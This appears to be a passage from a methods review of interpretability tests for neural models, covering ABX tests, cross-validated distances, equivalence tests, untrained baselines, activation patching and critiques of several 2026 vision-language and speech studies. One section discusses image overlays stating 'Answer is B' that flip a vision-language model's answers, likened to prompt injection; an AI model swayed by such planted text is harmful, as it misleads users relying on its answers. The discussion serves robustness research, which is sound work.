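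*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (2017) also applied ABX to a multimodal model, a network that learned from spoken descriptions of images, and found that its layers separated speech sounds better than the acoustic features it received as input. For tone of voice, the closest version of ABX is *Prosodic ABX* (2026), which adapts the method to prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech).

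### Counting photographs instead of edits

ABX can make a sample look larger than it is. With 100 objects, each in red and blue, the tester can use the two versions of one object as A and B and either version of another object as X, which gives 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 triples. The triples are not independent, because each object appears in 396 of them.

Repeated edits of one image cause the same problem. Suppose the 100 pairs in the invented example had come from only 10 photographs, each edited 10 times with different shades. Results from the same photograph tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the mean is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent pairs, so the 100 pairs give only as much precision as about 18 independent ones. The standard error at layer 30 rises from 0.010 to 0.023, and the excess of 0.020 there is less than one standard error above zero.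 The excess at layer 16 is still more than eight standard errors above zero.

The easiest solution is to average the results for each photograph, then treat the photographs as the sample. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data, should draw whole photographs along with all their edits. A third option is mixed-effects regression, which estimates both the average effect and how much photographs differ. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* uses this method to compare models' ABX error rates.

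If one speaker's recordings are in both the training and the test data, a probe for tone can do well by recognising the speaker. Rahul and colleagues put all of each speaker's recordings in either the training or the test data, except when the probe had to predict the speaker's identity.

### Distances between averages

The shift between two photographs is an exact number because the model is deterministic. The distance becomes noisy when the tester compares averages, such as the average state for 50 red objects and the average for 50 different blue ones, because each average depends on which objects the tester picked. The two averages would differ even if the layer didn't respond to colour, and the errors don't cancel out because a squared distance can't be negative.

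Write *x* and *y* for the true averages, and suppose each estimate has independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of *P* dimensions. The expected squared distance between the estimates is

‖*x* − *y*‖² + 2*P*σ²

With 1,000 dimensions, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a true squared distance of 4, the expected squared distance between two noisy measurements is 4 + 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 24. If the true distance were zero, it would still be about 20.

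A cross-validated distance removes this bias. The tester splits the objects into two halves, estimates both averages in each half, and takes the dot product of the two differences:

*d*²_cv = (*x̂*₁ − *ŷ*₁)·(*x̂*₂ − *ŷ*₂)

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so their product averages zero and the expected result is 4. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) derives this for brain scans, along with how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Noise can make a single estimate negative, which is reasonable when the true value may be zero.

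Estimates from split data vary more at random than the simple estimate. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) show in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* that with two halves, the part of the variance that comes from noise alone is twice as large. In the example, the standard deviation rises from about 1.1 to 1.4, so the simple estimate is 24 ± 1.1 and the split-data estimate is 4 ± 1.4. Splitting the data into more parts makes this increase smaller.

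Caplette and Lippé prove that the cross-validated distance equals the average squared distance between conditions minus the average squared distance within them, both taken across the two halves. Each half contains only half the objects, so its averages are noisier. Across the halves, the squared distance would be about 44 between red and blue and about 40 between two averages of the same colour, which again leaves 4. The cross-validated distance is therefore a kind of excess shift, measured against a second sample of the same colour.

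The bias is worst when noise differs between the conditions or layers being compared. If the tester has fewer lamplit photographs than daylit ones, the lamplit average is noisier and will seem further from everything else. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues simulated data that were pure noise, slightly correlated between neighbouring conditions. Analyses using simple distances favoured one of two equally wrong models in about 77% of runs, while those using cross-validated distances favoured each model equally often.

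Matched pairs have this problem too when the tester averages their difference vectors to find a colour direction. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of length 1 still has a length of about 0.1.

Cross-validation works less well for measures based on angles. Noise pulls a correlation towards 0, which pushes the correlation distance (1 minus the correlation) towards 1. Caplette and Lippé note that raw correlation distances in brain recordings start near 1 before the stimulus appears and then fall, although they should rise. Their version of cross-validation corrects the direction of this change but can't remove all of the bias. Cosine distances between averages have a similar weakness.

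### Claiming that a layer does not respond

A non-significant result is poor evidence that a layer has no response, because a small or noisy test can miss a real one. Supporting that claim requires an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the smallest excess shift that would matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the excess lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, the tester can conclude that any excess is too small to matter. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

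With a margin of 0.02 in the invented example, layer 4 passes because its 90% interval, −0.017 to −0.003, lies within ±0.02. Layer 30 fails because its interval, 0.003 to 0.037, extends above 0.02. After correction for 32 layers, the data therefore show neither a response at layer 30 nor the absence of one. If layer 30's true excess were zero, the tester would need about 215 photographs for an 80% chance that the layer passes.

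Layer 4's colour shift was 0.050, so the layer does respond to recolouring. Its result supports only the claim that recolouring doesn't shift it noticeably more than the nuisance edit does.

The average shift after a null edit is a sensible starting point for the margin. The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, because almost any interval will pass if the margin is wide enough.

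In the emerald study, MAE's average drop in the probe's margin was 0.02, with a 90% interval from about −0.42 to 0.46. The estimate is near zero, and the data can rule out an average drop of 1, but they can't rule out one of 0.3.

### What a rising profile leaves open

Rao (2026), in *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers*, ranked the layers of a text-only language model, Llama 3.1 8B, by how strongly they responded to correctness. He wrote 15 pairs of short texts, five each on code, facts and mathematics. Each pair had a correct version and a subtly wrong one, such as a text that gives the freezing point of water as 0°C and another that gives it as 4°C. He averaged each layer's states over each text and measured the cosine distance between the averages for the two versions.

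The distance rose from 0.0000107 at layer 1 to 0.0162 at layer 31, a more than 1,500-fold increase. Rao concludes that the late layers make the finest distinctions of meaning. He describes the distance as rising steadily across the layers, but he also lists layer 0 among the ten most sensitive, which is impossible if the distance rises throughout.

Rao reads the distances as responses to meaning because the two texts in each pair differ so little in form. But changing a digit also changes the input when both versions are true. "Water is liquid at 4°C" and "water is liquid at 9°C" would make a good nuisance pair. If their distance rose just as steeply, the profile would not be evidence that the model responds to correctness. Rao doesn't report nuisance edits, intervals or an untrained baseline for the profile. He acknowledges that 15 pairs is a small sample and that larger sets would make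 the result more robust.

Even a meaningless change produces a response that varies from layer to layer. *Chaos in reason* (2026) slightly changes the state of a single token and tracks the disturbance through a language model. The disturbance grows rapidly in the first few layers, levels off in the middle and shrinks near the end. Its size is almost exactly proportional to the size of the initial change, which is another reason to make nuisance edits the same size as the attribute edits. Rao's curve has a different shape, but he used a different model and distance measure, so only nuisance edits in his own setup could show whether correctness explains the curve.

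Rao also compares his ranking with a ranking of the layers by how much they depend on word position. The rank correlation is −0.735, with p = 0.0000017. That p-value treats the 32 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers are alike, and Rao mentions filling in some values by interpolation. Any smooth rising curve would have a strong negative correlation with any smooth falling curve.

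The best evidence for the ranking comes from fine-tuning. When Rao applied his two fine-tuning methods to the top ten layers, the model averaged 49.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 41.9% for ten randomly chosen layers. However, he used only one random set, and all of its layers were between 2 and 22, so the advantage may come from tuning late layers, whether or not they respond to correctness. The original model scored 51.2%, so tuning either set lowered the average.

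### Whether the model learned the response

A selective response to colour at layer 16 doesn't show that the model learned the attribute, because colour is already in the pixels and layers with random weights can pass it on. An untrained baseline is the same test, with the same pairs and measure, run on the same architecture with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a formal test. The tester computes a score *T*, such as the standardised effect, for the trained network and for *B* random versions of it. Then

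*p* = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for 32 layers would require 639, so using the highest score across all layers as *T* takes much less computation.

The paper applies the test to probes on BERT, with 100 random versions. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the gap grew in later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks. Words like "terrible" and "table" carry much of this information, and random layers preserve it. The relevant measure is therefore how much better the probes do on the trained network than on the random ones.

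The tester can also randomise only part of the network. For the geographical coordinates of place names, the paper kept the word vectors of a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. For the mug, keeping the trained encoder and randomising the language model would show what the language model's training adds.

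*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of control for four vision-language models. It replaced the weights of the projector and the language model with random ones, and accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. It also measured how closely two sets of states line up in the middle layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a condition with noise:

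| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| OV-Q2-0.5B | 0.987 | 0.736 |
| OV-1.5-8B | 0.963 | 0.615 |
| Q2.5-VL-3B | 0.902 | 0.681 |
| Q2.5-VL-7B | 0.745 | 0.669 |

The paper attributes the high values to training rather than the architecture. The results for the first three models support this, but random weights already produce 64% to 90% of the trained value. In the last model, training adds only 0.076. The paper reports only one random value per model, so it is hard to tell whether another random draw would have closed that gap.

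A network that has learned a great deal can also score about the same as an untrained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probe scores for an untrained copy were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every chemical property, and for drug-likeness they were 0.581 untrained and 0.586 trained. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules. The paper concludes that its probes could not detect what training had achieved. If a model does no better than random weights on an attribute test, the tester should likewise say that the test found no evidence of learning, unless an equivalence test supports a stronger claim.

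Comparing a trained model with a randomly initialized one can't show which kind of training produced a response. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) therefore ran ABX tests on versions of a speech model, wav2vec 2.0, trained on speech, trained on other sounds, or not trained at all. If the version trained on other sounds separated vowels as well as the version trained on speech, it would be wrong to attribute that ability to training on speech.

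Earlier training checkpoints, which are weights saved during training, serve the same purpose. For LLaVA, the most useful ones are the original CLIP encoder and the language model as it was before it saw any images. If the encoder already has the full excess shift for colour, multimodal training did not create it. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison between mPLUG-Owl's encoder and the original CLIP encoder. With a series of checkpoints, the tester can also see whether selectivity grew during training or was there from the start. The tester must use the same pairs and measure throughout, and normalise each checkpoint separately because training can change the overall size of the states.

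## Three published tests and what their results support

Three studies from 2026 show how these standards work out in practice. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, changed the meaning of captions. Koduru and colleagues compared recordings of the same sentence in different speaking styles. *Same Answer, Different Representations* describes what happens when photographs are moved, rotated or written on while the objects in them stay the same. All three studies measured only trained models, so they can't tell whether training produced a response. Whether the response is specific to the attribute depends on what each study compared it with:

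| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Meaning of a caption | Photograph, question, true caption | Reworded captions, random captions |
| Koduru and colleagues | Speaking style | Sentence, speaker | None within a style |
| *Same Answer, Different Representations* | Position, size or angle of the picture, or text on it | Question, objects shown | Unrelated photographs, random text, empty boxes |

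### A false caption against a reworded one

In Structured Semantic Stress Evaluation (S3E), a test by Zhao and colleagues, a vision-language model receives a photograph and two captions, marked A and B, and must reply with the letter of the better match. One caption is always true. The other can be a false caption that changes an object, an attribute, a relation or the word order. It can also be a true rewording or a random caption from another item. The researchers present each pair in both orders and read the state of the last token before the answer.

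Their score, *S*, is the cosine distance between the state in a trial and a reference state. The reference comes from a trial with the same photograph and the same order of options but no false caption. The main result is the difference

excess shift = *S*(false caption) − *S*(reworded caption)

averaged over the two orders. An item counts only if the model chose the true caption over the false one both times. Between 79% and 85% of the 11,522 items passed, depending on the model. This rules out wrong answers as the cause of the shift, along with a habit of always answering "A".

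The captions come from three public benchmarks of image-caption pairs that are hard to tell apart. Five people judged each item in a sample of 120. By majority vote, the rewording kept the meaning in 96.7% of the items, and the false caption was a valid change of meaning in 95.0%. The false caption sounded natural in 89.2% and changed only one factor in 88.3%.

The audit results don't cover the reworded captions used in the main comparison, however. These "lexical controls" are a second set that Zhao and colleagues added for this study, and the paper doesn't state how many words they change. The false captions have an average word overlap of 0.63 with the true ones, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two captions combined. For comparison, two ten-word captions that differ in two words have an overlap of 0.67. If the lexical controls change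 fewer words than the false captions do, part of the excess comes from the size of the edit.

The table shows the distances at one layer per model. The random-caption column follows from the differences that the paper reports.

| Model | Reworded | False | Random | Excess shift | Standardised effect | Excess, margins matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 0.0003 | 0.0096 | 0.0112 | 0.0093 | 5.45 | 0.0089 |
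| Qwen3VL-2B | 0.0063 | 0.0254 | 0.0410 | 0.0190 | 2.12 | 0.0137 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.0032 | 0.0413 | 0.0812 | 0.0381 | 2.01 | 0.0247 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 0.0651 | 0.1332 | 0.1479 | 0.0681 | 4.28 | 0.0627 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 0.1362 | 0.2655 | 0.2360 | 0.1293 | 2.85 | 0.1405 |

The excess was positive in at least 99.9% of items in every model, so sampling error can't explain it. Gemma3-4B had the smallest excess but the largest standardised effect, because its response hardly varied from item to item.

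Across the three Qwen models, the excess grows almost sevenfold with size. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models may form a stronger response to false captions, but they don't call this a scaling law. Dividing each excess by the same model's distance for random captions gives 46%, 46% and 55%, which removes most of the growth. The growth therefore comes mainly from the larger models' states differing more in general.

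### How the choice of layer affects the result

For each model, Zhao and colleagues picked the layer with the strongest response to false captions and used it for every comparison. They acknowledge that this choice depends on the data. Picking the strongest layer can inflate the measured effect, but it can't have produced the effect from noise alone. Even the smallest standardised effect, 2.01 over 9,785 items, puts the excess about 200 standard errors above zero, far more than the highest of 36 noisy layers would reach by chance.

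The choice of layers affects the apparent size of the response. The distance for false captions doubles from Qwen3VL-4B to Qwen3VL-8B at the chosen layers. Its average over the top half of each model's layers, a range the researchers specified in advance, rises by only 20%, from 0.064 to 0.077. That average shows that the response to false captions isn't confined to one layer. But it doesn't subtract the distance for reworded captions, so it can't show whether the excess over that distance is equally widespread.

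### One true caption or two

A trial with a reworded caption offers the model two true captions, so both answers are correct, while a trial with a false caption has only one correct answer. The researchers read the model's state just before it answers, when a clear preference for "A" or "B" should show up strongly. The excess could therefore reflect the difference between a clear choice and a near tie, regardless of what the false caption says.

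Some of the study's results fit this explanation. Random captions also leave only one right answer, and in four of the five models they shift the state further than false captions do. In Gemma3-4B and Qwen3VL-4B, a false caption that shares most of its words with the true one produces over 80% of the excess that an unrelated caption does. Zhao and colleagues treat random captions as a reference for general mismatch and don't expect false captions to exceed them. That is reasonable, since random captions differ in many more ways, but it means the reworded captions are the only control that supports their claim.

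The excess also hardly depends on what the false caption changes. In Qwen3VL-4B it is 0.0674 for attributes, 0.0683 for objects and 0.0687 for relations. We would expect such similar values if the layer mainly registers that one caption is wrong. In Ahtesham and Zhong's text tests, by contrast, selectivity differed several-fold between kinds of meaning change.

The third result comes from a small intervention in which Zhao and colleagues pushed states along the main direction of variation in the false-caption trials. In layer 27 of Gemma3-4B and layers 26 to 28 of Qwen3VL-4B, this changed the answer in 47% to 49% of trials, while pushing in a random direction changed at most 0.5%. A direction that runs from answer "A" to answer "B" would also change close to half of the answers, because pushing every state towards "A" changes only the answers that would have been "B". At layer 24, where Qwen3VL-4B's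 main result comes from, the push changed 3.3% of answers.

The study tests whether confidence explains the excess. It defines the margin as the model's score for the expected letter minus its score for the other, and repeats the analysis on the half of the items where the margins in the two trials are closest. The excess stays positive in all five models (last column of the table). But the margins in this half can still differ widely. For Qwen3VL-4B, they differ by up to 8.75, so the odds of choosing the expected letter differ by a factor of up to about 6,300. The strictest cut-off, for Qwen3VL-2B, still allows a factor of about 10.

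A second analysis uses regression to adjust for margin and word overlap. The adjustment reduces the excess from 0.0381 to 0.0105 in InternVL3-2B but raises it slightly, from 0.1293 to 0.1409, in Qwen3VL-8B. The margin therefore explains much of the excess in InternVL3-2B and apparently none in Qwen3VL-8B. The regression assumes a linear relation between margin and distance, which may not hold when one set of trials has clear answers and the other has near ties.

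A better control would keep the decision the same. Suppose the photograph shows a red mug, the true caption says so, and the rival caption mentions a blue, azure or green mug. The right answer is then the same in every trial. If the layer's state changes more between "blue" and "green" than between "blue" and "azure", the layer is responding to more than the presence of a false caption.

### Better differentiation or fragility

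Zhao and colleagues concede that a larger shift may mean that the model separates the captions better, or that its decision is more fragile. They therefore call the result "stress sensitivity" and advise against using it to certify a model as reliable. This concession is important because the paper's title and opening suggest that something is wrong beneath the correct answers. Some shift is necessary for answering correctly, since a model that prefers the true caption when the other is false, and has no strong preference when both are true, must have different states in the two cases by the time it answers.

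The fragility reading would need separate evidence. The benchmark behind S3E labels 4,000 of its false captions by whether a model's answer changes when the options swap places, the prompt is reworded or the question is repeated, but Zhao and colleagues don't use these labels. Fragility would be supported if items with a large excess had less stable answers, while differentiation would be the better explanation if their answers were more stable.

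### The same sentences in seven styles

Koduru and colleagues used 31,896 pairs of recordings from Expresso. In each pair, one of four speakers says the same sentence in two of seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad or whispered. They studied the encoder of the speech-recognition model Whisper and three models that pass encoded speech to a language model: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma.

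At each layer, CKA measured how similar the set of states for one style was to the set for another. A probe at each layer also predicted the style of recordings from a speaker it had not been trained on, where guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

In Whisper, CKA between styles never fell below 0.92, while the probe's accuracy rose from about 51% at the first layer to a peak of 83%. The main text places that peak at the last layer, but an appendix lists 83.5% at layer 24 and 81.6% at the last layer. Koduru and colleagues conclude that Whisper encodes style even though its states for different styles are geometrically almost identical. They attribute the similarity to Whisper's training, which rewards it only for transcribing the words.

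CKA can't support the second half of that conclusion, because it is unaffected by any constant offset between the two sets of states. A consistent style direction would produce both results, but the only way to confirm that Whisper has one is to examine the difference vectors.

Low CKA is just as hard to interpret, because a probe can tell styles apart about equally well whether CKA is low or high. In the late layers of Chroma's encoder, CKA falls to between 0.03 and 0.06, which Koduru and colleagues describe as the largest separation between styles in the study. But the probe scores about 85% there, only slightly more than in Whisper, where CKA is close to 1.

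The study also lacks a baseline comparing two takes in the same style. If two happy takes also gave a CKA of 0.05 in Chroma's late encoder, style would not explain the low value.

### From the encoder to the answer

The table shows the probe's results at successive points in the three models that have a language model, and ends with how often each model named the tone correctly when asked. All figures are percentages.

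| Model | Best encoder layer | Projector | Decoder entry | Decoder middle | Decoder exit | Tone named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.3 | 81.3 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 53.7 |
| Chroma | 85.3 | none | 57.2 | 79.9 | 59.5 | 22.6 |

At Qwen2-Audio's projector, CKA drops from about 0.95 to 0.60, while the probe loses only 3.5 points. Koduru and colleagues explain that the projector is a linear map, which can reshape the states without destroying information. This is correct in principle, and a little reshaping can be enough to lower CKA this much. Suppose each state has one number that depends on the sentence, with a standard deviation of 10, and another that varies at random from take to take, with a standard deviation of 5. With many sentences, CKA between two styles is about 0.94. If the projector doubles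 the second number, CKA falls to 0.50, although no information is lost and neither number depends on style.

Koduru and colleagues also retrained Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to read and content harder to read. A simple classifier then identified the style from the projector's output 93.3% of the time, but the model's own accuracy at naming the tone fell slightly, to 18.0%. They conclude that style and content are so entangled that no linear projector can separate them. The classifier's success suggests a simpler explanation, that the language model never learned to use the style information in the new output because it stayed frozen.

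The paper's account of Chroma relies most heavily on CKA. It reports that style "collapses completely" at the boundary between the encoder and the language model, because CKA there is close to 1. For the same reason, the probe analysis leaves out the 36 layers of Chroma's first language model. But when probing resumes after those layers, the probe scores 57.2%, four times the chance level, so the collapse can't be complete.

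Accuracy then recovers to 79.9%. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the later layers partly reconstruct the style from context, but the same sentences occur in every style, so the words provide little information about it. Layers can't create information about a recording, so the style must either have been present at the entry in a form the probe missed or have reached the later layers by another route. A nonlinear probe did no better at the entry (55.7%), which makes averaging over time a likely cause of the low accuracy there.

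The scoring also accounts for part of the drop between the encoder and the answer. The researchers asked each model to describe the tone briefly and sorted the replies by keyword. "Amused" counted as happy, so a model that used this word for a laughing speaker got no credit. A reply that contained both "happy" and "laughing" also counted as happy, because "happy" came first in the keyword list. Qwen2.5-Omni often described sad speech as "sleepy", which suggests that it detected the slow, quiet delivery but labeled it differently.

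The chance level of 14.3% is too low a baseline for these replies. No keyword category corresponds to "enunciated", yet models scored 37% to 52% on that style, so "neutral" was presumably an accepted answer for it as well as for the default style. If so, a model that always replied "neutral" would score 28.6%, more than Qwen2-Audio or Chroma scored. Those two do seem to make little use of style, but the gap between 82% for a trained probe and 20% for an open description overstates how much information goes unused.

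Qwen2.5-Omni's results are more convincing, with 93.9% on whispering and 85.1% on laughter. Koduru and colleagues attribute its lead over Qwen2-Audio to its additional training in generating speech. The two models have similar encoders but different projectors and language models, and these differences could also explain the lead.

The study then divides the models into those that identify tone from the words and those that identify it from the sound. It compares how much information the named tone gives about the sentence and about the style. The words' share of this information is 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. This share is inflated because there are far more sentences than styles, so the researchers repeated the calculation with the sentences grouped into seven clusters. The order of the models stayed the same, but Chroma fell to 0.318, which would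 put it among the models that identify tone from the sound.

### Moving a picture and writing on it

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tests how stable a vision-language model is under image edits that are supposed to leave the content unchanged. The main results come from Qwen3-VL-2B on about 14,000 images with multiple-choice questions. The edits include shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, shrinking it, rotating it by 30 degrees and writing "Answer is B", or another letter, on it. The paper measures the flip rate, which is the share of edits that change the model's answer. It also measures drift, which is the cosine distance between the final-layer states before and after an edit, as a percentage of the average distance between unrelated images.

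| Edit | Flip rate (%) | Images with at least one flip (%) | Drift (% of distance between unrelated images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 6.2 | 16.8 | 4.1 |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5 | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Scaling | 7.9 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Rotation | 12.2 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Text that states an answer | 19.2 | 23.9 | 77.7 |

Across all edits, 37.6% of images had at least one flip. This figure depends on the number of edits per image, which was about 24. If flips occurred independently at the average rate of 7.9%, about 86% of images would have had at least one. The flips must therefore be concentrated in a minority of images, probably those where the model was already unsure.

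Even the geometric edits can change the correct answer, since rotating a photograph can change whether one object is to the left of another or above it. The study includes this caveat and a small check on 100 images, using edits that can't move anything. Blurring flipped 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression flipped 7.4%, so layout changes can't account for all the flips.

### Whether the answer stayed the same

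The 77.7% average is the study's most striking evidence that a model can keep its answer while its state moves almost as far as it would for an unrelated image. The average includes edits that changed the answer, but these can't explain the whole result. Even if every one of them had moved the state by the full distance between unrelated images, the remaining edits would still average about 72% of that distance.

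The more serious problem is that the study takes its two measurements from different answers. It decides whether the answer flipped by comparing the model's scores for the listed options, but it measures this drift on an answer the model writes in its own words, averaged over the answer's tokens. The model could give option C the highest score both times but write "a wooden bench" the first time and "the answer is B" the second, and the states would then differ because the texts differ.

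*Same Answer, Different Representations* notes that freely written answers add variation of this kind, and it bases its general conclusions about drift on other readout positions. At the last token before the answer, with the options listed, the overlay still has the largest effect, with a cosine distance of 0.082, compared with 0.024 for rotation and 0.005 for a sideways shift. But the study doesn't report the distance between unrelated images at this position, so the claim that the state moves almost that far rests on the written answers.

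The result also doesn't generalise well to other models. In Gemma-3-4B, the same measure gives 0.042 for the overlay, which is 18% of the 0.229 for unrelated images, and rotation has a slightly larger effect than the overlay. In Gemma-3-12B, the overlay reaches 21% of the value for unrelated images. The study measures only the final layer, so it can't show where the drift begins in any of these models.

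### Whether an overlay preserves meaning

The best-controlled part of the study compares three overlays with the same box in the same place. One contains an answer, one contains random characters with a similar amount of ink, and one is empty. The drift columns give cosine distances.

| Overlay | Flip rate, Qwen3-VL-2B (%) | Flip rate, Gemma-3-4B (%) | Drift before the answer, Gemma-3-4B | Drift in the written answer, Gemma-3-4B |
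|---|---|---|---|---|
| States an answer | 19.2 | 20.3 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Random characters | 6.4 | 12.4 | 0.010 | 0.034 |
| Empty box | 4.3 | 8.4 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

The empty box shows the effect of covering part of the picture, and the random characters add the effect of marks that look like writing. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the text's content accounts for another 12.8 points of the flip rate. The study concludes that the model reads the overlay as an instruction, and the controls support at least the weaker claim that it reads the text.

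This makes it hard to say that the overlay preserves the image's meaning. The objects in the scene are the same, but the picture now contains a claim about the question the model has to answer. A person taking the same test would notice the claim too, and might reasonably treat it as a hint. The study compares the overlay to prompt injection, hiding instructions in a model's input. It is better to treat the statement as an attribute edit, where the attribute is what the writing says, and the random characters as its nuisance edit.

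On that reading, Gemma-3-4B's excess shift before the answer is 0.022, about two thirds of the overlay's total effect. In the written answer, it is 0.008, about a fifth of the total. Most of the drift in the written answer would therefore have occurred even with meaningless characters in the box.

The choice of letters also affects the flip rate. Every overlay named an option that the model had not chosen. The overlays made a correct answer wrong in 10.7% of cases and a wrong answer correct in 22.0%, even though only one in three of the overlays on wrong answers named the correct option. If the corrections came mostly from overlays that named the correct option, about two thirds of those overlays worked. The model seems much more likely to switch to the named option when that option is correct, which suggests that its answer depends on the picture as well as the text.

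Another useful test would add an overlay that repeats the model's own answer, which has the same kind of text but gives the model no reason to change that answer. If this overlay shifted the state as far as the others do, the drift would come from reading the sentence. A much smaller shift would make the conflict between text and picture the more likely cause.

The same ambiguity affects the finding that larger models are no more stable. From Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-3-12B, the flip rate for overlays that state an answer rises from 20.3% to 31.6%. Better reading could explain this increase, since a model that reads better would be easier to sway with text. But it can't explain why the flip rate for a sideways shift also rises, from 9.7% to 14.5%.

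### When rewording has the larger effect

*How Language Models Compress and Compare*, a study of text-only models, shows why these tests depend on the comparison edits. It measured how strongly the tokens in a multiple-choice prompt were linked in the model's final layer, where two tokens are strongly linked if their states vary together. The study divided the average strength of the links between different answer options by the average strength within an option. Rewording a prompt sometimes changed this ratio more than changing the prompt's meaning did.

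The ratio describes how the tokens of one prompt relate to one another, whereas the other studies measure distances between two states. Rewording a prompt can change the ratio by making one option longer or by altering the grammar. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about natural rewrites, but it doesn't predict the size of the effect in a vision-language model.

The same study also included a stricter test that kept the number of tokens the same. In one prompt, Alice is left of Bob and the question is who is on the left. The meaning change replaces "left of" with "right of", and the control renames Alice and Bob as Clara and David. In 30 such comparisons with one model and 20 with another, reversing the relation affected the late layers more than changing the names did. However, the measure subtracts the links to the wrong answer from the links to the right one, and reversing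 the relation swaps which answer is right. Even if the links didn't change, a score of 0.2 would become −0.2, so this swap alone could produce a difference.

Of the three designs for multimodal models, only S3E would directly detect when rewording a caption moves the model's state more than changing its meaning does. S3E applies both edits to the same caption and measures their effects in the same way, so the excess shift would be negative, provided that the reworded captions change as many words as the false ones do.

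The speaking-style study keeps the words fixed, so rewording can't affect it, but without second takes it would miss the equivalent problem in speech. The overlays in *Same Answer, Different Representations* allow this kind of comparison for written text. If the marks mattered more than the message, random characters would have produced more drift than a stated answer. To make the comparison for the depicted scene, the study would need an edit that changes the correct answer, such as removing the object the question is about, as well as the shifts and rotations that don't change the answer.

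## Checking whether the model uses the attribute

A layer can respond selectively to colour without affecting the answer, because later layers may not use that response. Suppose the difference between the model's scores for "blue" and "red" is a weighted sum of the three numbers in a state, and recolouring the mug moves that state by (0, −0.6, 0.8). The difference rises by 0.6 if the weights are (0, −1, 0), but doesn't change if they are (1, 0, 0). The shift has a length of 1 in both cases, and a probe would read the colour equally well. In speech models, Koduru and colleagues found that the states revealed a speaker's style more reliably than the models' answers did. To find out whether the model uses a state, the tester has to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

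### Copying a state from the blue run

Activation patching on the mug pair takes five steps:

1. Show the model the red mug, ask "What colour is the mug?" and record the scores for "red" and "blue".
2. Do the same with the blue mug and store the state of every token after every layer. Keep the pair only if the model answers "red" the first time and "blue" the second.
3. Run the red mug again. After layer 16, replace the states of the 40 mug tokens with those stored from the blue run, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.
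4. Record the new scores and whether the answer is now "blue".
5. Repeat for other layers and other sets of tokens.

The first two steps already show that the model uses the recolouring somehow, since nothing else differed between the runs. Patching shows whether a particular layer's response, at particular tokens, is part of the route to the answer. Let *m* be the score for "blue" minus the score for "red". Then

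patching effect = (*m*_patched − *m*_red) / (*m*_blue − *m*_red)

If *m* is −4 for the red mug, 6 for the blue one and −1 after the copy, the effect is 0.3. The model still answers "red", but the copied states influenced the scores.

In a model like LLaVA, where the image enters only through the token sequence, copying every token's state after any single layer always reproduces the first word of the blue run's answer. This is because the later layers receive exactly what they received in the blue run. Copying just the last token's state after the final layer also always reproduces the first word, because that state alone determines it. Only partial copies, such as the mug's tokens or the question's tokens at a middle layer, can show where the model keeps the colour it uses.

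### Controls, and what a result allows the tester to claim

Each control puts something else into the red-mug run:

| What the tester puts in | Expected answer | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Every token at every layer, from the blue-mug run | "Blue" for every pair | The tokens don't line up, or the code has a fault |
| The chosen tokens, from a darkened red mug | "Red" | Changes unrelated to hue also alter the answer |
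| The chosen tokens, from an unrelated photograph with nothing blue in it | "Blue" only rarely | Disruption alone can produce "blue" |
| The chosen tokens, plus random noise as large as the red-to-blue difference | "Blue" only rarely | Disruption alone can produce "blue" |

Suppose copying the mug's tokens changes 80 of 100 answers to "blue" and the last three controls change at most 3. Then the states of those tokens after layer 16 contain information that differs between the photographs and that later layers use to answer this question. An earlier layer may have computed it, and the model may not use it for other questions.

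The copy also transfers every other difference between the photographs, including traces of the editing tool. A narrower copy moves the state only along a colour direction *v* estimated from other objects:

*h*_patched = *h*_red + [(*h*_blue − *h*_red)·*v* / ‖*v*‖²] *v*

If this changes the answer about as often as the full copy does, colour is a much more likely explanation than editing traces.

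A failed copy is harder to interpret because the colour may already have moved from the mug's tokens to the question's tokens, or other tokens may hold it as well. A failure therefore shows only that copying at that layer and set of tokens was not enough to change the answer.

### Largest shifts and successful repairs

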